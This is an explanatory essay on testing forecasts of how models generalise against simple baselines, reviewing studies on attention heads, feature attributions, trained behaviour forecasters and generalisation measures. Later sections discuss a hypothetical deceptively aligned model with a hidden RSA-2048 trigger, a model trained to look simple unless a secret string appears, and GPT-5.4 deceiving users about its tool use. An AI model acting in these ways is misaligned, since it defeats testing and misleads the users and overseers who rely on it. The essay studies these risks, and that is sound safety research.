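The last column shows that attention patterns can separate models that depth, weight decay and number of heads cannot. The 30 models in each held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so the hyperparameter forecast can rank them only by number of heads, which had no significant effect. Its score was therefore almost certain to be near 0.5, and this does not show that hyperparameters are useless for forecasting new settings.

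A breakdown by setting supports this. Li and colleagues looked at each multilayer combination of depth and weight decay that produced OOD accuracies both above and below 50%. In every one, the median model without a hierarchical head was no better than the bottom quarter of models with one. However, each combination has only 30 models, and they report a statistically significant difference for only one combination, three layers with a weight decay of 0.001. Their other significant results pool several combinations.

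The most useful missing baseline is a regression that combines hyperparameters with attention. Any increase above 0.95 on random held-out models would directly measure what the attention patterns add. Running each model on a few OOD strings would probably also reveal its rule, because a short program can easily label bracket strings. The forecast is therefore interesting only if the forecaster is not allowed to run the model on OOD data, as in Chan's procedure.

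In a second experiment, Li and colleagues removed hyperparameters as a factor by studying 79 language models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. The models turned statements into questions, and their training data fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule correctly gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

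Some models had an early head that attended to the main clause's verb, and its presence predicted the main-clause rule with an AUROC of 0.76. The result is less impressive as a yes-or-no forecast. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule, and those models made up 85% of all that followed it. This implies that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so forecasting it for every model would be right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasting it only for models with the head. Both forecasts would have an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.80. Li and colleagues report F1 scores but do not include this majority baseline.

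Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. In the bracket models, they forced every head to spread its attention evenly. This lowered OOD accuracy in models with one kind of hierarchical head, which always attends to the points where too many brackets have closed. OOD accuracy rose in models with the other kind, whose focus depends on how the string ends, so that attention pattern was suppressing the rule it predicted. This rise appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified heads by ID behaviour, as in the forecast, the intervention tended to lower OOD accuracy for both kinds. In the question models, disabling the heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one point.

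A correct forecast in this study is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster has found the mechanism. Someone who believed the heads were the mechanism could have predicted the models' out-of-distribution answers well but been wrong about the effect of removing the heads.

### Feature attributions and ten labelled examples

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tested whether feature attributions on ten out-of-domain examples could rank models better than accuracy on the same ten examples. A feature attribution explains a model's answer by scoring how much each word of the input contributed to it.

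HANS, one of the datasets Singhal and colleagues used, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to predict whether the second follows from the first. "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" does not imply "The manager knew the athlete", but a model may predict that it does because the first sentence contains the second. To estimate how much a model relies on this shortcut, Singhal and colleagues compared the attributions on the words that both sentences share. They call the resulting number a factor. The more a model seemed to rely on the shortcut, the lower they ranked it.

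They varied the models' OOD accuracy by adding small amounts of target data to the training of some copies. They then drew hundreds of random sets of ten examples and counted how often each method put a pair of models in the right order. The figures give this as a percentage of pairs. Three of the datasets are synthetic. In their training sentences, a grammatical feature and the word "the" both predict the label. In PAWS, the task is to decide whether two sentences with swapped words mean the same thing.

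| Target data | Accuracy on ten labels | Average confidence | Best attribution factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, irregular past verb | 90.9 | 50.9 | 92.8 |
| Synthetic, "-ing" verb | 94.5 | 58.0 | 94.9 |
| Synthetic, adjective | 89.9 | 50.5 | 93.5 |
| PAWS | 88.7 | 9.2 | 91.4 |
| HANS, second sentence a run of words from the first | 90.6 | 40.4 | 91.3 |
| HANS, second sentence a clause of the first | 81.6 | 52.8 | 87.1 |

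The best factor beat the ten labels on every dataset, by between 0.4 and 5.5 points. This lead comes partly from hindsight, because the best factor was chosen after the results were known. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that someone with only ten examples could not be sure of choosing the best factor. On PAWS, they designed two factors around the swapped words. One scored 91.4%, but the other scored 76.2%, well below the ten labels.

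The winning factors also came from people who already knew the shortcut. For the synthetic data, Singhal and colleagues call this a generous assumption, close to knowing how the dataset was built. Factors that didn't target the shortcut scored at most 75.2% on HANS and 74.3% on PAWS. Much of the insight in the winning forecasts therefore came from choosing the factor, before anyone computed an attribution.

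Attributions helped most when two models were nearly equal in accuracy. For one pair, with accuracies of 95% and 98%, the factor was always right, while the ten labels were right only 58% of the time.

When the models had different architectures, two of the factors tracked the type of model rather than how well it generalised. On PAWS, two RoBERTa models had accuracies of 69.7% and 82.9%, an ELECTRA model had 80.5% and a DeBERTa model had 71.8%. One factor almost always ranked the RoBERTa model above the other model in the pair, which was right for the better RoBERTa and wrong for the worse one. The other factor always ranked the RoBERTa model lower. When Singhal and colleagues pooled results across datasets, these two factors still scored about 83%, against 61% for the ten labels, but each dataset had only three pairs of models, so a factor could easily do well by luck.

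The comparison doesn't include a forecast from training settings, the baseline that did best in Li and colleagues' study. Someone who knew how much target data each copy had seen could probably have ranked the copies without any attributions or labels. The comparison also doesn't include agreement between models. On PAWS, average confidence put the models in almost exactly the wrong order. Ranking the least confident model first would have been right about 91% of the time, nearly as often as the best factor. But nobody could have known in advance to reverse the order, and reversing it on HANS would have given only 60% and 47%.

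### A trained forecaster and frontier models

A forecaster can also be a neural network. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained what they call a Behavior Forecaster to predict how a reasoning model will behave. The forecaster starts as a copy of that model, reads one question with the model's written reasoning and answer, and predicts one of two things:

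- Rerun consistency is the chance that the model would give the same answer if someone ran it again.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much less often the model would give that answer if someone removed a particular part of the question.

Levy and colleagues got the true values by running the model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version. If the model gave an answer in nine of ten runs on the full question and in three of ten with one sentence removed, that sentence's sensitivity is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67.

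Levy and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, on questions about facts from Wikipedia (FEVEROUS), logic puzzles (RuleTaker) and mathematical word problems (TreeCut). They compared their forecaster with two frontier models of the time, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text and made the same forecasts without any training examples. The table gives rank correlations between the forecasts and the true values, including those for versions of the forecaster trained on only part of the text.

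| Forecaster | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, sees question, reasoning and answer | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Trained, sees question and answer | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Trained, sees question only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sees everything | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4, sees everything | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| OLMo's attention (sensitivity) or answer probability (consistency) | 0.160 | 0.129 |

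In the main comparison, the full version scored slightly higher still, at 0.731 and 0.571. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.041 on counterfactual sensitivity (95% interval 0.013 to 0.068) and by 0.263 on rerun consistency. It also outscored both frontier models when Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second reasoning model, Qwen3.5-2B.

Levy and colleagues conclude that removing the reasoning substantially hurts forecasts of both counterfactual sensitivity and rerun consistency. But for counterfactual sensitivity, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so nearly all of that score was available from the question and the answer. Reasoning mattered much more for rerun consistency, though even there a trained forecaster that saw only the question did at least as well as the frontier models that had read everything.

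The pooled figures also combine datasets with different results. On rerun consistency for FEVEROUS, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the trained forecaster, 0.607 to 0.580. Most of the forecaster's overall advantage came from RuleTaker, where it scored 0.627 and the frontier models scored 0.069 and 0.245.

The hardest test is a dataset that the forecaster has never seen. Levy and colleagues trained it on two datasets, tested it on the third, and then trained it briefly on the third. The table below compares these results with the frontier models' scores on the same datasets, which Levy and colleagues did not do.

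| Task and new dataset | Before training on it | After training on it | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
| Sensitivity, RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| Sensitivity, TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
| Consistency, FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Consistency, RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
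| Consistency, TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

Before training on the new dataset, the forecaster did worse than both frontier models in five of the six rows. After training, it did better than both in five of the six. The forecaster did keep its lead when Levy and colleagues made a smaller change, holding out only the numerical questions in FEVEROUS.

The win therefore shows that the text contains information about OLMo's future behaviour that a network can learn from thousands of labelled examples, but it is not evidence that anybody understands OLMo. Levy and colleagues do not claim that it is, and present the forecaster as a way to make predictions without an explanation. The network seems to have learned something closer to a trend fitted to one kind of question than to general knowledge of how OLMo works.

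A fairer comparison would give the frontier models some labelled examples too, and would include three more baselines: the average result for each dataset, the average for the most similar training questions, and a single extra run of OLMo. Levy and colleagues rule out repeated runs because they take too much compute for everyday use, but someone testing the claim could do one.

A judge may find the trained forecaster most useful as a baseline. Someone who has the same labels and claims to understand OLMo should be able to forecast its behaviour better than a network that offers no explanation.

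### Sharpness, norms and rules of thumb

Theorists have long looked for a quantity, computed from a trained network and its training data, that predicts how well the network generalises. They usually try to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. Although this work doesn't address distribution shift, it provides the largest comparison between theory and trivial predictors.

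*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 generalisation measures, including norms and sharpness. Norms measure the size of a network's weights, and sharpness is how easily small changes to the weights spoil the network's fit to the training data. Theory suggests that networks with small norms and low sharpness should have small generalisation gaps.

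They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for seven hyperparameters, until each network fitted the training data almost perfectly. They scored each measure with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of network pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. A measure could score well just by reflecting one influential hyperparameter, so they also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter.

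Jiang and colleagues used a rule of thumb for each hyperparameter as a baseline, such as "deeper networks have smaller gaps" or "more dropout gives a smaller gap". (Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training.) The table compares these rules with the best sharpness measure and with path norm, the best of the main norms they tested.

| Hyperparameter that differs | Best sharpness measure | Path norm | Rule of thumb |
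|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.252 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.270 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.934 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.153 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.338 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.178 | 0.171 |
| Average | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.588 |

Jiang and colleagues treat the rules of thumb as seven separate measures and give them no overall score. Their average score is 0.588, higher than that of any measure in the paper's main results. A forecaster who looked up which hyperparameter had changed and applied the usual rule would have beaten the best sharpness measure on average. Most of the difference comes from dropout, where the rule is almost always right and sharpness is little help. Sharpness did better on four of the seven hyperparameters, though only slightly on two of them. The rules had an advantage because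 they summarise years of experience with similar networks.

Some measures did worse than chance. One based on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input had an average correlation of −0.434, so networks that scored as simpler tended to have larger generalisation gaps. Parameter count had a correlation of −0.154 because bigger networks generalised better.

Comparing all pairs of networks at once would have made path norm look little better than a trivial predictor. Its correlation was 0.373, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on a network's depth would score 0.362. When only one hyperparameter changed at a time, the depth-only measure fell to 0.11 but path norm still scored 0.311, so path norm contains information beyond depth.

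Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue against judging measures by their average performance, because a theory is only as strong as its worst failure. They trained about 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one type of change. A coin flip would be wrong only half the time, so no measure beat it in the worst case.

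This standard is very strict, and the rules of thumb, which Dziugaite and colleagues did not test, might fail it too. Most measures did reliably predict the effect of more training data, but the researchers had divided the measures by the square root of the training set's size before taking any logarithms. Part of this success may therefore come from the trivial rule that more data gives a smaller gap.

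They also forecast the size of the gap and compared each measure with guessing the same value for every network. Many measures had a lower worst-case error than this constant guess. However, they fitted a line to predict the gap from each measure on the same networks they used for scoring. A line with zero slope is a constant guess, so no measure could do worse than the constant. A fairer test would use new networks and include a regression on the hyperparameters.

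In a 2025 paper also titled *Position*, Zhang and Louis argue that many of these measures are fragile. A small change to training, such as a different learning rate, can reverse the trend in a network's path norm as the training set grows, while barely affecting the network's performance. They also found that one of the most reliable measures, which resembles sharpness, does not reflect differences in the data's complexity at all.

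Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, they tested 16 pairs of measures, each combining sharpness with complexity, and found that well-chosen pairs explain generalisation well across a range of settings. Success depended heavily on how far they perturbed the weights when measuring sharpness, and even well-chosen pairs failed in some cases.

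### Comparing the four results

| Study | Strongest simple rival | What the comparison establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hyperparameters | Attention adds information among models with the same depth and weight decay, but forecasts worse than hyperparameters overall |
| Singhal and colleagues | Accuracy on ten labels | Attributions can rank similar models slightly better if someone already knows the shortcut |
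| Levy and colleagues | Frontier models without training examples | A network can learn to forecast behaviour on familiar kinds of question |
| Jiang and colleagues, Dziugaite and colleagues | Rules of thumb about hyperparameters | Some measures carry information about the ID gap, but none has clearly beaten the rules |

Facts about how a model was trained were the hardest baseline to beat wherever researchers tested them, and a developer already has them. A judge comparing many models should therefore always include a forecast from hyperparameters and training data, and should check whether the method still helps among models that share these. Only the bracket experiment provides good evidence of such a gain on out-of-distribution data, and that evidence comes from tiny models on an artificial task.

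The main results of all four comparisons are also about rankings, so even the clearest win doesn't show how closely the method could predict a model's actual OOD accuracy.

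## What a win, a tie or a loss shows

The table shows how far each outcome should change a judge's mind, using invented probabilities for two tests. The baseline has large errors in one test, but in the other its errors are close to the noise limit, so even an expert can rarely improve on it. The judge starts out 20% sure that the forecaster understands the model.

| Test | Outcome | Chance with understanding | Chance without | Judge's belief afterwards |
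|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline has large errors | Win | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Baseline has large errors | Tie | 30% | 40% | 16% |
| Baseline has large errors | Loss | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Baseline near the noise limit | Win | 15% | 10% | 27% |
| Baseline near the noise limit | Tie | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| Baseline near the noise limit | Loss | 10% | 15% | 14% |

The first row, for example, is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%. The same win raises the judge's confidence much less when the baseline leaves little room for improvement.

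### A tie

A tie gives no evidence of special understanding, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster has none. If the baseline is already near the noise limit, a tie shouldn't change the judge's belief. The forecaster may also understand why the baseline works. Someone who has worked out that a rebuilt test set is harder for every model will forecast about the same accuracy as the fitted line. The judge can check for this understanding by asking the forecaster when the baseline will stop working, then testing the answer.

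A method can also tie with a baseline overall but do better or worse on particular cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. They took real conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour was the share of these replies that showed it. Their simplest baseline used the previous model's rates as the forecast.

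The forecasts beat the no-change baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score was no better. However, they won in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that the method is useful when behaviour changes, but the evidence is weak. The baseline is bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed, and deciding each category by a coin flip would give at least 8 wins out of 11 about 11% of the time. Even a clear win would not have shown an understanding of how the model generalises, because the forecasts came from running the model.

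### A loss

A loss counts against the claim unless the baseline had more information, as ATC does when the developer never saw the target inputs.

A loss doesn't show which part of the forecaster's reasoning was wrong. The largest miss by Williams and colleagues was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations from after the release. Any error that remained had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, and these differences caused most of the error in the worst misses. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. That is a good reason to fix the simulation and repeat the test, but the original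 forecast still missed.

### A win

A win shows that the forecaster had predictive information the baseline lacked. That information might come from insight into the model, but it might also come from a better curve or more data. For example, Levy and colleagues' trained network beat frontier models on familiar kinds of question, although it provided no explanation of OLMo.

Giving the method and the baseline the same information rules out some of these alternatives. *Pando* (2026) does this for interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings. It uses models trained to follow a known decision tree and controls whether they explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. It scores each method by how much it improves predictions of new behaviour over methods that only question the model, with the same number of questions allowed for both. Without this matching,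 an interpretability tool could get credit for something that anyone could have learned by asking the model.

Beating a baseline supports a predictive claim, but a causal claim also requires an intervention. In Li and colleagues' question models, certain attention heads predicted which rule a model followed, but disabling them barely changed its answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

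Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They call prediction the strongest form of evaluation, because a forecaster must derive it from a hypothesis and can be wrong. Their main example is a translation model that makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, and one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect males, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, so only their predictions for new sentences, such as ones about female doctors, can distinguish them.

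They judge that none of four common families of interpretability method meets all three standards, and that attention fails all three, including prediction. Their verdict on attention seems too harsh, because attention patterns helped to forecast out-of-distribution behaviour among Li and colleagues' bracket models with the same depth and weight decay.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

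The most important case may be one that nobody can test, in which a model behaves well during testing and then misbehaves once it can safely do so. Evan Hubinger objects in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that skill at forecasting ordinary generalisation may not carry over to such a model.

Hubinger's shorthand for the problem is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knew at the time. A model could behave well until it sees those factors. Testers can't write a prompt that contains them, so the model would give the same answers as a harmless one on every test they can run. Any set of forecasts, however precise, would score equally well on both models.

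Alex Turner, another safety researcher, proposed a very demanding prediction test in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). A government supplies hundreds of varied prompts, and the developer has to forecast the model's next-token probabilities without running the model. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", the developer might forecast 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". The developer passes if the average error in log probability is below a fixed limit. The developer may use other AI systems only if it can predict their outputs equally well, which rules out training a similar model and watching what that model does.

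Hubinger replied by describing a highly capable model that imitates web text only to serve some hidden goal. A forecaster could predict its outputs well just by being good at predicting web text. The forecasts would stay accurate until the model stopped imitating web text, and would then fail without warning.

Turner accepted that a forecaster could make some progress using the statistics of web text. But Turner argued that to get the error below some level, a forecaster has to model the network's relevant circuits, at least implicitly, and so learns much of how the network works. On this view, the RSA-2048 example shows only that a deceptive model of this kind is possible. Turner doubted that training would produce one, and expected developers to make forecasts throughout training and on a series of gradually larger models, so they would not first encounter a deceptive model after its training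 was finished.

Hubinger answered that this might be true, but that without strong reasons to believe it, nobody should treat a pass as proof of safety. Turner came to agree and recast the proposal as one test among many, and also conceded that different algorithms could produce the same probabilities within the allowed error. In March 2024 Turner withdrew support for the proposal for a different reason, having stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the kind of hidden disloyalty that Hubinger had in mind.

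The test has practical problems too. Turner thought even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably be too hard to forecast. One commenter pointed out that a developer could make a model easy to forecast during the test by training it to give very simple answers unless a secret string came before the prompt.

Hubinger is right that no score on ordinary prompts can rule out a hidden trigger. But a baseline can test Turner's narrower claim that very precise forecasts require knowledge of the network. A judge could build the best predictor that uses only text statistics and see whether the developer's error is lower. Turner also suggested asking for forecasts of what the model will do after someone edits its internal activations, for example by switching off certain attention heads, a task where knowing web text would help little.

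The objection is weaker for abilities than for motives. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger expects behavioural tests to measure a model's abilities adequately. A model would find it hard to hide an ability while developers were training it to use that ability, but pretending to have good motives is much easier. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the hardest version of the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". AI systems have to reject catastrophic options, but nobody can safely test directly whether they will.

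### Average accuracy and rare failures

Hubinger also wants tests of understanding to cover the worst case, not just the average. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000, a forecast of no harmful answers is off by only 0.001 percentage points. With a million requests a day, the model would still give about ten harmful answers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each.

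| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. Even a perfect forecast of the first column would not show that the forecaster knew about this difference.

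Even a large test can miss a rare failure. OpenAI calculates that a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. In general, the rate needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the number of samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a version of the model they had altered to be less safe. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

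A claim to foresee rare failures therefore needs its own baseline. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test request produces the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests. In their formula, the logarithm of the riskiest request's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the riskiest in 10,000, and repeating the step gives 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

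The tail method underestimated the risk of the riskiest request in 34% of forecasts. A curve fitted to all the requests, which mostly reflects average behaviour, underestimated it in 72%. The tail method was still off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for the curve, so a forecaster could still do much better.

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source, so their method allows for a larger number of requests but not for a distribution shift. It also can't detect a hidden trigger, because if a model never misbehaves without the trigger, there are no small probabilities to extrapolate from.

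### A more informative test

A win is stronger evidence of understanding if the judge chooses shifts on which the baselines disagree or are known to fail, because a forecaster who understands the model should know which baseline's assumptions are wrong. For example, Yu and colleagues found that on video frames, COTT ranked ImageNet models fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74), while DoC ranked them largely in reverse (−0.69).

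A large shift can be uninformative. The NICO++ dataset shows objects against very different backgrounds, such as grass, rock and water, yet nine of Yu and colleagues' ten methods ranked models well on it. The judge should compute the baselines on several candidate shifts and check how far apart they are before looking at any results. Including some shifts on which the baselines work also helps, because otherwise a forecaster could win by always betting against them.

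The forecaster should then state the direction and size of the change, and the reason for it. "Accuracy will fall" is a weak forecast because accuracy usually falls. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines a stranger who makes many precise predictions about your future, all of which come true. They were so unlikely to succeed by luck that even clairvoyance becomes a reasonable explanation. The forecaster also has to give the reason in advance. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* argues that a theory gains more support from successful predictions than from facts its author already knew and built it to fit.

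Suppose a classifier decides whether people in photographs have blond hair. Nearly all the blond people in its training data are women with long hair, and nearly all the men have short hair. On ID data, the classifier correctly classifies 94% of blond women but only 40% of the few blond men. Someone might conclude from these scores that it treats being male as a sign that a person isn't blond. An analyst who has studied its internal workings says it relies on hair length instead.

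The judge picks two target sets that separate these explanations: blond women with short hair and blond men with long hair. All the figures are invented.

| Forecast | Blond women, short hair | Blond men, long hair | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 95% overall | 95% | 95% | 27 points |
| ATC | 93% | 92% | 24.5 points |
| ID accuracy for each sex | 94% | 40% | 45 points |
| Analyst | 45% | 90% | 4.5 points |
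| Result | 50% | 86% | – |

The analyst's skill score against ATC, the best baseline, is 1 − 4.5/24.5, or 0.82. On both sets, the analyst also got the direction right where the baseline that used information about the sexes got it wrong. A better curve fitted to the classifier's overall accuracy could not have done this.

The judge can still test the reason separately by retouching the photographs of short-haired women to lengthen their hair without changing its colour or their faces. If the analyst is right, accuracy on those pictures should rise from 50% to near 94%. If the classifier was failing because those photographs were darker or blurrier than the others, accuracy should stay near 50%.
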